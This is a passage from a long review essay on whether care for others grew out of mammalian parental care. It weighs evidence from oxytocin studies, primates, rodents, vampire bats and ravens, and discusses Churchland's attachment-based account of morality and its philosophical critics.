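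This is much better evidence than a small experiment with an unplanned analysis, but it comes from some of the same researchers. It also conflicts with Kroll and colleagues' finding that people's usual level of trust made no difference. The effect may appear only when the partner is anonymous, although an earlier study by Carolyn Declerck, described in National Geographic, found that oxytocin made people less cooperative with anonymous partners in another game. Ernst Fehr told the University of Zurich that oxytocin might strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate or reduce the fear that they will cheat, and that nobody yet knows whether women respond the same way.

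The trust studies don't directly test De Dreu's claims about groups, because an anonymous trustee is neither clearly an insider nor clearly an outsider. There seems to be no preregistered replication of the 2010 or 2011 experiments as large as the trust studies, so the evidence that oxytocin increases favouritism remains suggestive. Most of the experiments supporting the theory were also done with men, which is odd because the theory is based on nursing mothers.

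Other experiments suggest that oxytocin can benefit outsiders. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites one study in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both groups when they were not competing. Marsh, Scheele and colleagues (2017), in *Oxytocin-enforced norm compliance reduces xenophobic outgroup rejection*, found that oxytocin reduced the effects of xenophobia when people also received social cues to be charitable. These studies need replication as much as De Dreu's do, but if their results are right, oxytocin does not simply turn people against outsiders. Bartz's idea that oxytocin makes social cues more important could explain all these results, but unless researchers specify beforehand which cues matter, it could explain the opposite results too.

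### Oxytocin in chimpanzees and bonobos

Measuring the oxytocin that animals release themselves avoids the doubts about the spray. Liran Samuni and colleagues (2017) measured it in the urine of wild chimpanzees, which patrol the edges of their territories together and sometimes kill their neighbours. They found that oxytocin rose before and during conflict with other groups. The rise was larger when the group was more cohesive, but not when the rivals posed a greater threat.

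This pattern supports a link between oxytocin and solidarity more than one with defence. Rat mothers release more oxytocin when they face aggression, so we might expect chimpanzees to release more when their rivals are more dangerous, but they did not.

The study can't show that oxytocin caused the cohesion. *Intergroup conflict* cites evidence that chimpanzees groom one another and share food before they meet rivals. Both activities are associated with higher oxytocin in chimpanzees at other times, so preparing for a conflict might separately raise oxytocin and bring the group together. Stress could have a similar effect. *Uniting against a common enemy* reports that cortisol, a stress hormone, also rises on border patrols, independently of oxytocin. Measuring oxytocin in urine is also less reliable than measuring it in blood, and neither method shows what oxytocin does in the brain.

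Studies that measured people's own oxytocin also produced conflicting results. One study, reviewed in *Endogenous Oxytocin Release*, compared oxytocin in the saliva of Jewish-Israeli and Arab-Palestinian adolescents with their brain responses to in-group and out-group members in pain. Higher oxytocin was associated with a more biased response, but only in the Jewish-Israeli participants. By contrast, *Endogenous Oxytocin Release* itself reports that people whose oxytocin had risen showed no bias towards their own group in exchanges of money that required them to consider the other person's perspective.

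Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, but their groups often meet peacefully, and members sometimes groom or share food with outsiders. If oxytocin promoted friendliness in general, it should be linked to this behaviour. Cheng, Samuni and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, found no such link. This fits the view that oxytocin mainly supports bonds within a group, but it is weak evidence because small effects are easy to miss in wild animals.

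### Whether favouritism points to a parental origin

Parents favour their own young, so if care for others grew out of parental care, we would expect it to show favouritism too. But most theories of group living also predict favouritism, so finding it supports the parental-care theory over the others only if that theory makes it more likely. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, describe a theory, which they trace to Darwin, that generosity within groups and hostility between them evolved together. *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* explains how this could happen without any role for parental care. People who make sacrifices for their group do worse than its selfish members, but groups with many such people defeat groups with few. Theories based on reciprocity also predict favouritism, because people are more likely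 to meet insiders again and have their help returned.

The same paper notes that people favour members of their own group even when researchers create the groups arbitrarily. This is somewhat easier to explain if this favouritism evolved for alliances, in which any sign of who is on one's side could be enough to trigger it. Defenders of the parental account can reply that a mouse mother also uses a loose rule when she accepts whatever pups are in her nest. But those pups are helpless, while the members of an arbitrary group are usually healthy adults who don't need care. Prairie voles comfort familiar adults but not strangers, which shows that partiality doesn't require a rival group.

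It would be more useful to study which members of their own group people protect most. If protecting the group grew out of protecting young, people should do most for its weakest members, even those who can contribute nothing. If it evolved for conflict between groups, they should do most for the members who help the group win. De Dreu's 2012 experiment slightly supports the parental account, but it varied how much money people could lose, not how weak or useful they were. Researchers could test the two accounts by varying weakness and usefulness separately among unrelated adults.

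Hostility is harder to trace to parental care than favouritism is. Virgin mice care for pups without attacking intruders. Bonobo and chimpanzee mothers both nurse and carry their young for years, but bonobo groups are much more tolerant of one another. Parental care alone therefore can't explain why chimpanzees attack their neighbours. Competition for territory, food or mates is a more likely reason, and it could make animals hostile to outsiders whether or not their care for one another is built on parental care.

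## Reciprocity, interdependence and play as rival origins of care

Some researchers explain kindness without reference to parental care. An animal might help a companion because the companion will return the favour, because the helper needs the companion alive and well, or because play taught it to treat others fairly. Sarah Hrdy takes a middle position, tracing human kindness to the care of children by many adults. Several of these theories explain how helping benefits the helper but not what makes an animal help, so they may be compatible with an origin in parental care.

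### Reciprocity

*Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* describes the basic problem. Two unrelated individuals meet at random, and one can give the other a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself. Even if *b* is larger than *c*, helping leaves the helper worse off than doing nothing, so selection should remove the tendency to help.

In 1971, Robert Trivers proposed that helping can evolve if animals meet repeatedly and stop helping those that give nothing back. In later theorists' simplified version, mutual help can last when *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance that two animals that have just met will meet again, *c* is what the helper loses, and *b* is what the recipient gains.

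Suppose an animal loses 1 by helping and its partner gains 4. Mutual help then beats cheating only if *w* exceeds 0.25. If *w* is 0.5, the two animals meet twice on average. If they help each other every time, each gains 3 per meeting, or 6 in all. A cheat gains 4 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops helping. If *w* is only 0.2, they meet 1.25 times on average, and mutual help brings each animal 3.75, slightly less than the 4 it would gain by cheating.

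Vampire bats are the standard example of reciprocity. They live on blood, and a bat that fails to feed for about three nights can starve, so a mouthful of blood is worth far more to a hungry bat than to a full one. They also roost in small groups with the same companions night after night. *Reciprocity*, a review of how animals exchange help, describes experiments in which researchers removed a bat from a captive colony, kept it without food for a day, and recorded which bats regurgitated blood for it when it returned. As in the wild, bats gave more to those that had given more to them. Ripperger and Carter (2021) note in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* that females feed unrelated companions as well as relatives, and that these relationships develop through roosting together and grooming.

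Vampire bats also spend an unusual amount of time grooming one another. *Social Grooming in Bats* reports that captive vampire bats spent 1.5% to 6.3% of their time doing so, while four other group-living species spent at most 0.5%. All five species nurse their young, so parental care alone can't explain the difference.

The evidence from bats is partly correlational, and two bats might feed each other just because they are often together. Experiments on rats deal with this problem better because researchers can decide which partners are helpful. Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, had rats meet four partners on four consecutive days. Only some of the partners provided food. On the fifth day, each rat could give food to one of the four, and the amount of help it gave closely matched the amount it had received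 from that partner.

Rats also follow a looser rule, called generalised reciprocity, in which an animal that has received help becomes more helpful to anyone. *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats* points out that this rule can explain some apparent cases of repayment without requiring an animal to remember who helped it. According to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, only females follow it. Yuhan Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in mice, where receiving friendly contact led males, but not females, to comfort others more.

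Critics object that giving food in a laboratory apparatus is artificial and requires training. Rats groom each other without training. In *Experimental evidence for reciprocity in allogrooming among wild-type Norway rats*, Schweinfurth, Stieger and Taborsky (2017) changed how much grooming female rats needed and how their partners behaved, and found that the rats groomed those that had groomed them. They also groomed dominant partners more often than subordinates. If grooming among adults were an extension of parental care, we might expect the weaker animal to receive more of it. But these partners were not in distress, and an animal that grooms powerful companions for advantage might groom frightened ones for another reason.

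Reciprocity has the most trouble explaining help that nobody can return. In experiments where people can give money to an anonymous stranger, they give away 28% of it on average, and 63% of them give something. A common reply is that people still behave as if they lived in the small groups of our ancestors, where almost everyone met again. That may be right, but it implies that people have a motive to help that doesn't depend on evidence of repayment. Reciprocity also doesn't explain why distress matters so much. Mice groom anaesthetised companions, and some groom distressed strangers that have never done anything for them.

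### Interdependence

*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* uses the example of a tree to explain what it means to have a stake in another's welfare. The tree grows leaves for its own benefit, but the animals that rest in its shade are better off if it lives. They would therefore gain by protecting it, even though it could never notice or repay them.

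*Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) bases its account on a model of interdependence by Gilbert Roberts. In the model, an animal should help when *s* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *s* is the helper's stake, the share of the recipient's benefit that comes back to the helper. Suppose saving a hunting partner costs the helper 0.5 expected offspring and gives the partner 2. If the helper's stake is 0.3, it gets back 0.6 and should help, but if its stake is 0.2, it gets back only 0.4 and should not. Relatedness plays the same role in Trivers's argument about weaning, but an animal can have a stake in another without sharing its genes.

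*Cooperating to show that you care* lists long-term mating bonds among the things that give one individual a stake in another, and notes that helping can then benefit the helper even if nobody sees it. This fits prairie voles well, because a male who comforts his mate is looking after the mother of his pups, but it fits less well with mice that comfort strangers.

Tomasello and colleagues apply the idea to human foraging. They think early humans came to depend on partners for food, first when scavenging large carcasses and later when hunting. Anyone who needed partners had a reason to keep them alive, and people who took all the food or left the work to others would have found fewer partners.

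The best evidence for the interdependence account comes from comparing children with chimpanzees. In one experiment, two chimpanzees could reach food on a platform only by pulling both ends of a rope together. They often succeeded when the food was in two piles, but when it was in one pile, the dominant animal often took everything, and over repeated trials the pair stopped cooperating. Three-year-old children kept collaborating on a similar task whether or not the food was divided in advance.

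In another comparison, three-year-olds shared rewards more equally if they had worked together for them than if they had worked side by side or done nothing. Chimpanzees rarely let a partner take food, and working together made no difference.

The contrast may be smaller than these results suggest. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a study in which participants could choose whether a neighbour also received a reward. Five-year-olds did not favour the generous option, and seven-year-olds did so only when they got the better reward themselves. Chimpanzees behaved much like the older children, and both became more generous after others had been generous to them, which is closer to reciprocity than to interdependence. But Tomasello and colleagues cite work in which even two-year-olds preferred to get food for a companion as well as themselves.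 Small changes in procedure evidently have a large effect on the results.

If several hunters need the same injured companion, each benefits from the companion's recovery but does best if another hunter provides the help. Tomasello and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and reply that help among relatives faces it too. *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, a mathematical modelling paper, suggests that interdependence may produce little help without reciprocity. Very little helping evolved when the model prevented animals from responding to help they had received, even in groups of two, where each animal's stake in the other should be greatest.

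The theory is also only a partial alternative to parental care. Tomasello and colleagues say that lasting pair bonds and shared care of children clearly helped to establish the motivational and emotional foundations of human cooperation. They credit foraging mainly with the cognitive skills, such as forming a joint goal and understanding a partner's role. Concern for others could therefore have come from parental care, even if the ability to work together came from foraging.

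### Social play

In *Wild Justice* (2009), the animal behaviour researcher Marc Bekoff and the philosopher Jessica Pierce look for the beginnings of morality in play. Play-fighting uses the same bites and lunges as real fighting, so the players need ways to keep it friendly. A dog invites play by bowing, with its chest low and rump in the air. In Bekoff's earlier recordings of young dogs, wolves and coyotes, bows often came just before or after a head-shaking bite, which a partner could easily mistake for an attack.

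Stronger animals also handicap themselves. A large dog bites gently, lets a smaller one chase it, or rolls onto its back. If it bites too hard and its partner yelps or pulls away, it may stop and bow again before continuing. Bekoff and Pierce treat this as something like an apology and argue that animals that break the rules lose playmates. If so, young animals would learn restraint because others refuse to play with those that don't show it.

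Restraint in play is better evidence for fairness than for care. A dog that holds back keeps the game going, which benefits both players, and its partner needs no help. Making up after a hard bite is closer to care because it depends on how the partner reacts, but the biter might only want to resume the game. A better test would be whether the biter stays with the hurt partner when another playmate is waiting.

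Jaak Panksepp proposed that play has its own emotional circuit, separate from the one for nurturing. If he was right, friendliness has at least two sources in the mammalian brain, and play might teach an animal when to restrain itself while another system makes it respond to distress.

A lack of play could partly explain why isolation during adolescence impairs helping in mice, though mice play-fight much less than rats. Comparing species can't easily separate the effects of play from those of parental care, because play-fighting is most common in young mammals and birds whose parents feed and protect them.

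### Care of young by many adults

Hrdy (2009) argues in *Mothers and Others* that humans became unusually tolerant of and attentive to one another because our ancestors raised children together. Hundreds of human strangers can sit packed on an aeroplane for hours without anyone getting hurt, but she expects that the same flight full of chimpanzees would end with severed fingers. Babies who could engage several carers would have received more care, and adults who responded to other people's babies would have joined a network that also supported their own.

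Among living apes other than humans, mothers provide almost all the care. In humans, according to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, people other than the mother provide about half of it after early infancy. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* estimates that cooperative breeding, in which animals other than the parents help to raise the young, occurs in 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammals. Jamieson and Kohl's estimate for mammals was much higher, probably because they count more limited kinds of help. Among primates, only humans and the family of small monkeys that includes marmosets and tamarins have helpers that regularly provide much of the young's food.

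Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested whether this system is associated with generosity in general. They studied 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children, and placed food on a sliding board out of each group's reach. An individual could pull a handle to bring the food within reach of the others, but could not reach it while holding the handle, and the board slid away if the individual let go. They measured how often groups obtained food this way in the last two of five sessions, when every individual had had plenty of time to learn that pulling brought it nothing.

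The researchers ran control sessions with an empty bowl to check that the animals were not pulling for fun. In groups that kept providing food, they also blocked access with a fine mesh to see whether the animals understood when pulling would help anyone.

Burkart and colleagues found that the amount of care infants received from individuals other than the mother predicted generosity much better than brain size, social tolerance, cooperative hunting or any kind of social bond. Humans were about as generous as the trend among other primates predicted. One group of lion tamarins obtained food for one another in 98.6% of trials, and still did so in 90% after the researchers removed the breeding female.

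The result agrees with other research. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* reports mixed evidence of prosociality in apes and most monkeys, and the strongest evidence in monkeys that care for others' young. But the test compared only 15 species. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) notes that 11 of them were represented by one group each, and examines whether more groups would have changed the conclusion. A single group may not be typical of its species. *Prosociality in a despotic society* found that Japanese macaques gave food to others, although an earlier captive group had given almost none.

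Apart from humans, the cooperative breeders in the test were a marmoset and two tamarins, which all belong to one family, so the link between cooperative breeding and generosity rests largely on two independent evolutionary cases. Statistical methods can allow for relatedness between species, but they can't add more independent cases. If marmosets and tamarins are generous for some other reason that they share, it would be hard to detect with this comparison.

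Silk and House (2016), in *The evolution of altruistic social preferences in human groups*, weigh cooperative breeding against two other explanations: that human cooperation has the same foundations as cooperation in other primates, and that it depends on new abilities linked to our capacity for culture. They also regroup the scores from the 2014 test by whether a species breeds cooperatively, forms monogamous pairs or is polygynous. This is useful because care by individuals other than the mother includes care by fathers. If monogamous species whose fathers provide a lot of care are not especially generous, having helpers other than the parents might matter more than the total amount of care.

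Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, make the same distinction between fathers and other helpers. They also argue that marmosets and tamarins rarely give food to other adults under natural conditions. Most of the food they give up goes to young animals that beg, and the owners often resist. Experiments in which they give food to adults might therefore be weak evidence of how these monkeys normally behave.

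Defenders can partly reply with two studies of marmosets. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes marmosets that call the young over and wait for them to take food, so the giving isn't always a response to begging. *Higher social tolerance in wild versus captive common marmosets* reports that wild marmosets tolerate one another more than captive ones do, and attributes this to their greater interdependence. But the first finding concerns care of young, and the second fits both Tomasello's theory and Hrdy's.

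Like Jamieson and Kohl, Thornton and colleagues see no reason to think helpers need mechanisms different from those of parents. Their view weakens the claim that cooperative breeding produced a new kind of motive, but fits the parental hypothesis. It is still unclear whether those mechanisms also make helpers more generous to adults.

### Why care pays and how the brain produces it

A cat nurses her kittens because hormones and the feel of the kittens affect her brain. Cats evolved to nurse because kittens that got milk survived. Neither explanation replaces the other. Reciprocity and interdependence are mainly evolutionary explanations, since they describe how an animal that helps can leave more descendants. The claim that comforting uses the parental care system is about what happens in the animal's brain when it helps.

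Vampire bats show how parental care and reciprocity could both contribute to care for others. Mothers nurse their pups and also regurgitate blood for them, so adults that feed one another may be using a behaviour that first evolved for feeding young. Reciprocity would then explain why selection allowed them to feed unrelated adults too. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* describes an adoption in a colony that combined bats from distant sites, so bats of this species can also care for unrelated pups.

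Comparative evidence supports a similar history in primates. *Who Was Helping?* cites a study which found that food sharing among adults evolved where they exchanged food for mating or support in fights, but only in groups of species whose adults also shared food with infants. We would expect this pattern if food sharing began with feeding infants and was extended to adults because they benefited from the exchange, though the study does not show which brain circuits the animals use.

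The distinction between an act's motive and its evolutionary advantage also matters for the work on trapped rats. Engelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2024), in *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, found that rats preferred to work with partners that had earlier freed them from a trap, whether or not they were related. A rat that frees another can therefore gain a useful partner, but that may not be why it opens the door. It might act because the other rat's distress affects it, and selection might have preserved that response because it brought partners. Similarly, Silk and House (2011), in *Evolutionary foundations of human prosocial sentiments*, hold that empathy and concern for others motivate at least some human altruism, whatever evolutionary advantage it had.

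Frans de Waal asked why selection would extend care to unrelated adults. To answer him, the parental hypothesis needs an explanation such as reciprocity or interdependence. Repeated meetings and shared interests could make such care benefit the carer, and could also explain why prairie voles comfort familiar adults but not strangers.

An account of why care is advantageous rivals the parental hypothesis only if it also proposes a different mechanism. If the motive to comfort had originated in reciprocity, comforting should depend mainly on previous help, and a distressed animal that had never helped anyone should receive little. But in experiments by Yuhan Sun and colleagues, male mice that had received no contact still comforted stressed partners, so distress seems to trigger comforting, and social experience adjusts it.

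### Consolation in ravens and other birds

Birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years, and birds do not nurse their young. If birds console one another, they probably evolved this independently, so they offer a separate test of what makes consolation likely.

Fraser and Bugnyar (2010), in *Do Ravens Show Consolation?*, studied 13 hand-reared ravens in an Austrian aviary. After each of 152 fights, Bugnyar watched the loser for 10 minutes and recorded any friendly contact, such as preening or sitting against another bird. As a control, he watched the same bird for 10 minutes at the same time on a later day. On average, contact from a bystander came earlier after the fight than on the control day, or came only after the fight, in 38% of comparisons, while the reverse happened in 15%. Bystanders were also more likely to make contact after intense fights.

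Ravens that approached the loser of a fight had better relationships with the loser than with the winner, which suggests they were not making peace on the winner's behalf. They also do not appear to have been trying to avoid becoming the loser's next target, since losers did not attack bystanders significantly more after fights and the birds that approached were not the ones most at risk. Approaching could even be dangerous, as other ravens attacked 6 of 64 consolers soon afterwards.

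Fraser and Bugnyar's study is good evidence that ravens direct friendly contact at the losers of fights, but weaker evidence that they do so out of concern. The researchers did not measure stress, so we don't know how much the contact calmed the losers. They also did not record calls, so they can't rule out that losers called for company. Consolers generally had valuable relationships with losers, judged by how much the two birds preened each other, sat together and supported each other in fights. Once the researchers controlled for everyday friendliness, only kinship predicted who made contact.

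Rooks console only their mates, and the heart rates of greylag geese rise when a partner or relative is in a fight. Ravens console too, yet *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists them among species that have not shown generosity in experiments, along with two cooperative breeders, meerkats and cotton-top tamarins. Comforting and giving food may therefore have different origins. Burkart and colleagues themselves note that sharing, helping and comforting develop separately in children and depend on different neural mechanisms.

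Japanese macaques are the hardest case for a simple parental account. Fraser and Bugnyar cite a study in which macaque mothers whose offspring had just been attacked showed no sign of distress and did not try to console them. If mothers of a species with long and intensive maternal care don't console their own young after a fight, parental care does not automatically produce consolation. Monkey species differ, though, since *High-Ranking Geladas Protect and Comfort Others After Conflicts* reports comforting in geladas.

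Raven consolation fits several of the theories, because ravens have devoted parents, valuable allies and playful young. Consolation in zebrafish would be more informative, because zebrafish do not tend their young, but there is no evidence of it. The theories differ more clearly in their predictions about whom animals help and which brain circuits they use to do so.

| Account | Species that should help or comfort | Recipients they should favour | Expected circuits | Consolation in ravens |
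|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-opted parental care | Only those whose ancestors tended young | The helpless and distressed, as in Preston's model | Circuits for parenting, beyond those for general friendliness | Fits, if birds reused their own form of parental care |
| Cooperative breeding | Mainly those in which several adults raise the young | The young first, then other group members | Circuits for parenting that respond readily in non-parents | Fits poorly, since ravens breed in pairs |
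| Reciprocity | Those that meet the same partners repeatedly | Individuals that have helped before, related or not | Memory for past help, with any source of motivation | Fits if losers later console their consolers |
| Interdependence | Those that rely on mates or allies | Partners that would be hard to replace | Circuits that register a partner's value | Fits, since consolers had valuable relationships with losers |
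| Social play | Those that play when young | Regular playmates | Circuits for play and restraint | Fits if playmates console each other most |

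## Churchland's argument from attachment to morality, and its critics

Patricia Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, argues in *Braintrust* (2011) and *Conscience* (2019) that morality grew out of the attachment between mammal mothers and their young. Reviewers mostly accept the biology but are less convinced that it explains concern for strangers, the judgment that an act is wrong, or why anyone ought to behave well.

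### The argument step by step

Bregant (2012), in *In Brain We Trust*, summarises *Braintrust* chapter by chapter. Churchland's argument has five steps:

1. An animal's nervous system looks after the animal's own body. Fear and pain keep it away from danger, and safety feels good.
2. In mammals, selection modified this system so that a mother also responds to threats to her young. The hormones of pregnancy prepare her brain, and separation from her young then hurts while reunion is pleasant.
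3. Further small changes, especially in how the brain uses oxytocin and vasopressin, extended this care to mates, relatives and friends, and sometimes to strangers.
4. Better memory and learning allowed social mammals to predict what others would do and to solve shared problems, such as how to divide scarce food.
5. Solutions that worked became customs. Children learn them through imitation, approval and punishment, and come to feel that keeping them is right and breaking them is wrong.

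Publishers Weekly's review of *Conscience* quotes Churchland's own short version: "Attachment begets caring; caring begets conscience."

The earlier steps make the later ones possible but not inevitable. Only about 3% of other mammals form lasting partnerships, according to Bregant. Churchland explains this by arguing that care for others spread where its reproductive benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

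### Whether a parent's love is selfish underneath

If a mother protects her young only to end her own distress, any wider care that grew out of parental care could be self-interested too. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection probably led human parents to care about their children's welfare for its own sake.

Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, describes the possible motives in detail. Suppose a father hears his daughter coughing badly in the night. Whatever his motive, he believes that she needs help and that calling a doctor is the best way to give it.

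| Motive | What he ultimately wants | What makes him want to help |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | To do what helps his daughter most | Nothing further, since this is already his ultimate desire |
| Avoiding future pain | Pleasure and freedom from pain | A belief that he will feel bad later if he does not help |
| Ending present pain | Pleasure and freedom from pain | Distress at her cough, and a belief that helping will end it |

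A parent could also have both altruistic and selfish motives, as Sober and Wilson expect. They see no reason to think altruism was less available to selection than a selfish motive, or that it uses more energy. Their case therefore depends on altruism producing care more reliably.

Two of their arguments concern a father who helps his daughter because he feels distress. On some nights he might not feel any, and when he does, it has to be strong enough to make her welfare matter more to him than chocolate ice cream. An altruistic father would help without needing to feel distress. Stich replies that fear also works through feelings. He argues that selection could have given people a direct desire to avoid danger, but it gave them a feeling that is much stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of stubbing a toe. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that altruism needs fine adjustment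 too, since an altruist has many ultimate desires and the one for the child's welfare usually has to outweigh the others.

Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are more reliable than one. Suppose each motive independently led a parent to help 90% of the time. Both would then fail only 1% of the time. But a backup also has disadvantages, and natural selection often doesn't produce one, even for an organ as vital as the heart. Stich says that Sober and Wilson give no reason to think the benefits of a second motive for parental care would outweigh its disadvantages.

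Their best argument is about learning. Suppose the father gets up for his daughter every night for a month and never feels better afterward. If he helps only because he expects relief, he should eventually learn to stop. An altruistic father's help doesn't depend on that expectation. Stich finds this argument powerful, because a parent who helped only for relief would hardly care for the child at all after losing the belief that helping brings it.

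However, Stich suggests that the father's expectation might not be an ordinary belief. People follow grammatical rules that they can't state, and a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change how they speak. Stich calls such belief-like states "sub-doxastic". If the father's expectation of relief were just as resistant to evidence, he would go on helping reliably, but his desire to help would still be instrumental.

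Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled out the possibility that parents are selfish. He gives no evidence that parents have a sub-doxastic expectation of relief, but the possibility is enough to weaken an argument based on reliability alone. Armin Schulz later defended Sober and Wilson's argument against Stich. Batson thinks the question can be settled without evolutionary arguments, because egoists have no plausible explanation for the results of his experiments on empathic concern.

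In *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, Piccinini and Schulz also consider where a desire came from. They argue that an unlearned desire to help is adaptive if helping is reliably beneficial from one generation to the next. Newborn mammals always need milk, so parental care seems a good example. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count a desire as "classically" altruistic only if selection did not favour it purely for its bearer's own reproductive success. Parental love may not meet this condition, but care for strangers would if, as Batson suggests, it spread from parental care without selection favouring the extension.

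This seems a poor reason to rank kindness to strangers above parental love, because the evolutionary benefit of a desire doesn't change whose welfare the desire is for.

### How much depends on oxytocin

Churchland relies heavily on oxytocin to explain how care spread from offspring to friends. According to Bregant, she cites experiments in which people with more oxytocin trusted others more and were better at reading other people's feelings. He does not question this emphasis, but later results make it hard to defend. A large registered replication found no general effect of oxytocin on trust, mice without oxytocin still comfort cagemates in pain, and prairie voles without oxytocin receptors still form pair bonds.

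Churchland was more cautious than some enthusiasts for oxytocin. She warned against spraying it around to reduce social tension, and she noted that earlier forms of oxytocin and vasopressin contributed to reproduction before mammals existed. She could also reply that her argument only needs some mechanism of parental care to have spread to other relationships, whichever chemicals it uses. This reply would preserve the third step of her argument but remove much of her evidence for it. Better support now comes from the finding that mice use some of the same neurons to care for their young and to comfort adults, although this doesn't show which use came first.

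### From loved ones to strangers

A mother might give up almost anything for her two sons but feel nothing when she reads that children across town have no heating. Nothing would be wrong with her attachment to her sons, but it would not have led her to care about other people's children.

Churchland could accept this. In a review of *Conscience*, the sociologist Nicholas Christakis quotes her claim that "we would have no moral stance on anything unless we were social". This makes social feeling necessary for morality, but not sufficient. Churchland could add that the mother will learn to keep promises and not to steal, because she has to live with her neighbours. But that only explains why the mother would treat people she meets fairly, not why she should care about children who will never affect her or her sons.

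One of Churchland's objections to utilitarianism also applies to her own argument. The Agonist's review of *Conscience* (2019) quotes an analogy she takes from the philosopher Simon Blackburn: even if each person should floss his own teeth, it doesn't follow that he should floss everyone else's. Churchland means that utilitarians need further premises to get from each person's desire for happiness to a duty to promote everyone's. She likewise needs a further premise to get from each parent's love for their own children to concern for all children.

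The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that, when we weigh the consequences of an act, a stranger's welfare should count as much as our own children's. Churchland replies that this demands too much. She applies Clark Glymour's point that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, and says that parents, by and large, could not neglect their own two babies to care for twenty unknown orphans. The Agonist accepts this, but notes that the objection does not depend on her evolutionary account, since John Rawls had a similar worry about moral theories that ask too much.

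This reply justifies putting one's own children first, but not indifference to others. Parents who can't give strangers' children equal weight might still give them half as much, or a tenth. The mother in the example gives them none, and she can't say that caring is impossible, because she could easily afford a small donation towards their heating.

Partial love is also compatible with impartial rules. A rule that lets all parents put their own children first treats every parent alike, and it can still require them to help other children. This may be the best answer to the objection that attachment is partial. But people arrive at such a rule by thinking about everyone's position, which takes more than attachment. Churchland is also sceptical of basing morality on rules.

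### From caring to norms

Al-Saleh, in a review of *Braintrust*, imagines someone whose neighbour is beating his wife. The observer may pity the woman, feel angry with the man, feel an urge to help her by calling the police, and judge that the beating is wrong. Parental care could explain the pity and the urge to help. The judgment is harder to explain, because the observer could also make it about a beating that happened centuries ago, whose victim can no longer be helped.

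Churchland explains such judgments through customs that solve shared problems. She rejects the psychologist Marc Hauser's proposal that people are born with universal moral principles. She argues that humans could all come to value honesty without an inborn principle of it, just as they know how to make boats without a gene for boats.

Churchland's account explains why different societies have similar norms, but not why moral norms feel different from practical ones. A man whose boat sinks regrets building it badly, but if he betrays a friend, he feels guilty. Churchland's best reply is that disapproval hurts because people need to belong, so children who learn norms through approval and punishment come to feel some of that hurt even when nobody knows what they have done. This plausibly explains guilt, but it works less well for fairness, because people can resent getting an unequal share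 from a partner they don't care about. Tomasello's account, based on foraging together, explains that resentment more directly.

Culture may also shape what people ultimately want. Stich (2016) argues in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* that psychological altruism could exist without having a purely evolutionary explanation. For example, a society might teach its children to care about strangers until they do so for the strangers' own sake. This would help Churchland explain concern for strangers, but it would give parental care a smaller role.

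Churchland thinks people usually reason from remembered cases, not from rules. If deer are about to eat an absent neighbour's young cherry trees, you chase them off and mend the fence without consulting a rule about always helping neighbours. She also argues that the Golden Rule has exceptions, since a manager may have to fire an incompetent employee even though the manager would not want to be fired.

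Justia's *Thinking About the Brain* (2019) disagrees with Churchland and sides with philosophers who base morality on rules, including Aquinas, Kant and Rawls. One reason to agree is that cases remembered from life among friends may be a poor guide to treating people who seem very different. A rule against torture protects those people even if nobody sympathises with them.

### Whether morality needs empathy

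Churchland finds it strange to leave feelings out of deciding what our obligations are. Kant thought that conduct has true moral worth when someone acts "not from inclination but from duty" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He could have admired a tax inspector who feels little warmth for anyone, even his family, but refuses bribes, repays his debts and speaks up when his office blames the wrong person.

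The inspector's case is consistent with Churchland's account of how morality began. He may have learned his standards from people who cared about one another, much as we learn a language that others created. But if he really is moral, a person can be moral without much attachment to anyone.

In *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?* (2011), the philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that morality does not require empathy and that empathy can even interfere with it. In *Against Empathy* (2011), he argues that empathy is neither a component nor a necessary cause of moral judgment. For example, a woman can think it wrong to break a promise to a dead man, who has no feelings for her to share. Prinz also argues that empathy is not what makes people act on their moral judgments. He thinks these judgments involve other emotions, such as disgust, guilt, admiration, and anger at cheating.

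Prinz uses "empathy" to mean sharing another's feelings, and he thinks what Batson measures might better be called concern. He considers concern somewhat more useful to morality, though still of limited use. Churchland's argument relies more on concern than on sharing feelings. Bregant notes that Churchland even doubts that we understand other people by simulating their emotions, because someone who sees an angry face may feel ashamed or even pleased. Prinz's objections to empathy therefore damage her argument less than his positive theory does. If morality depends mostly on anger and guilt, as he argues, she has to show that they come from attachment too. McDougall tried to show this for anger by tracing moral indignation to the urge to protect the young.

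The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a broader attack in a later book, also called *Against Empathy*, arguing that empathy is biased and can stand in the way of justice. Batson's finding that concern can conflict with fairness supports this. But Bloom recommends compassion guided by reason, and compassion could have grown out of parental care even if he is right about empathy.

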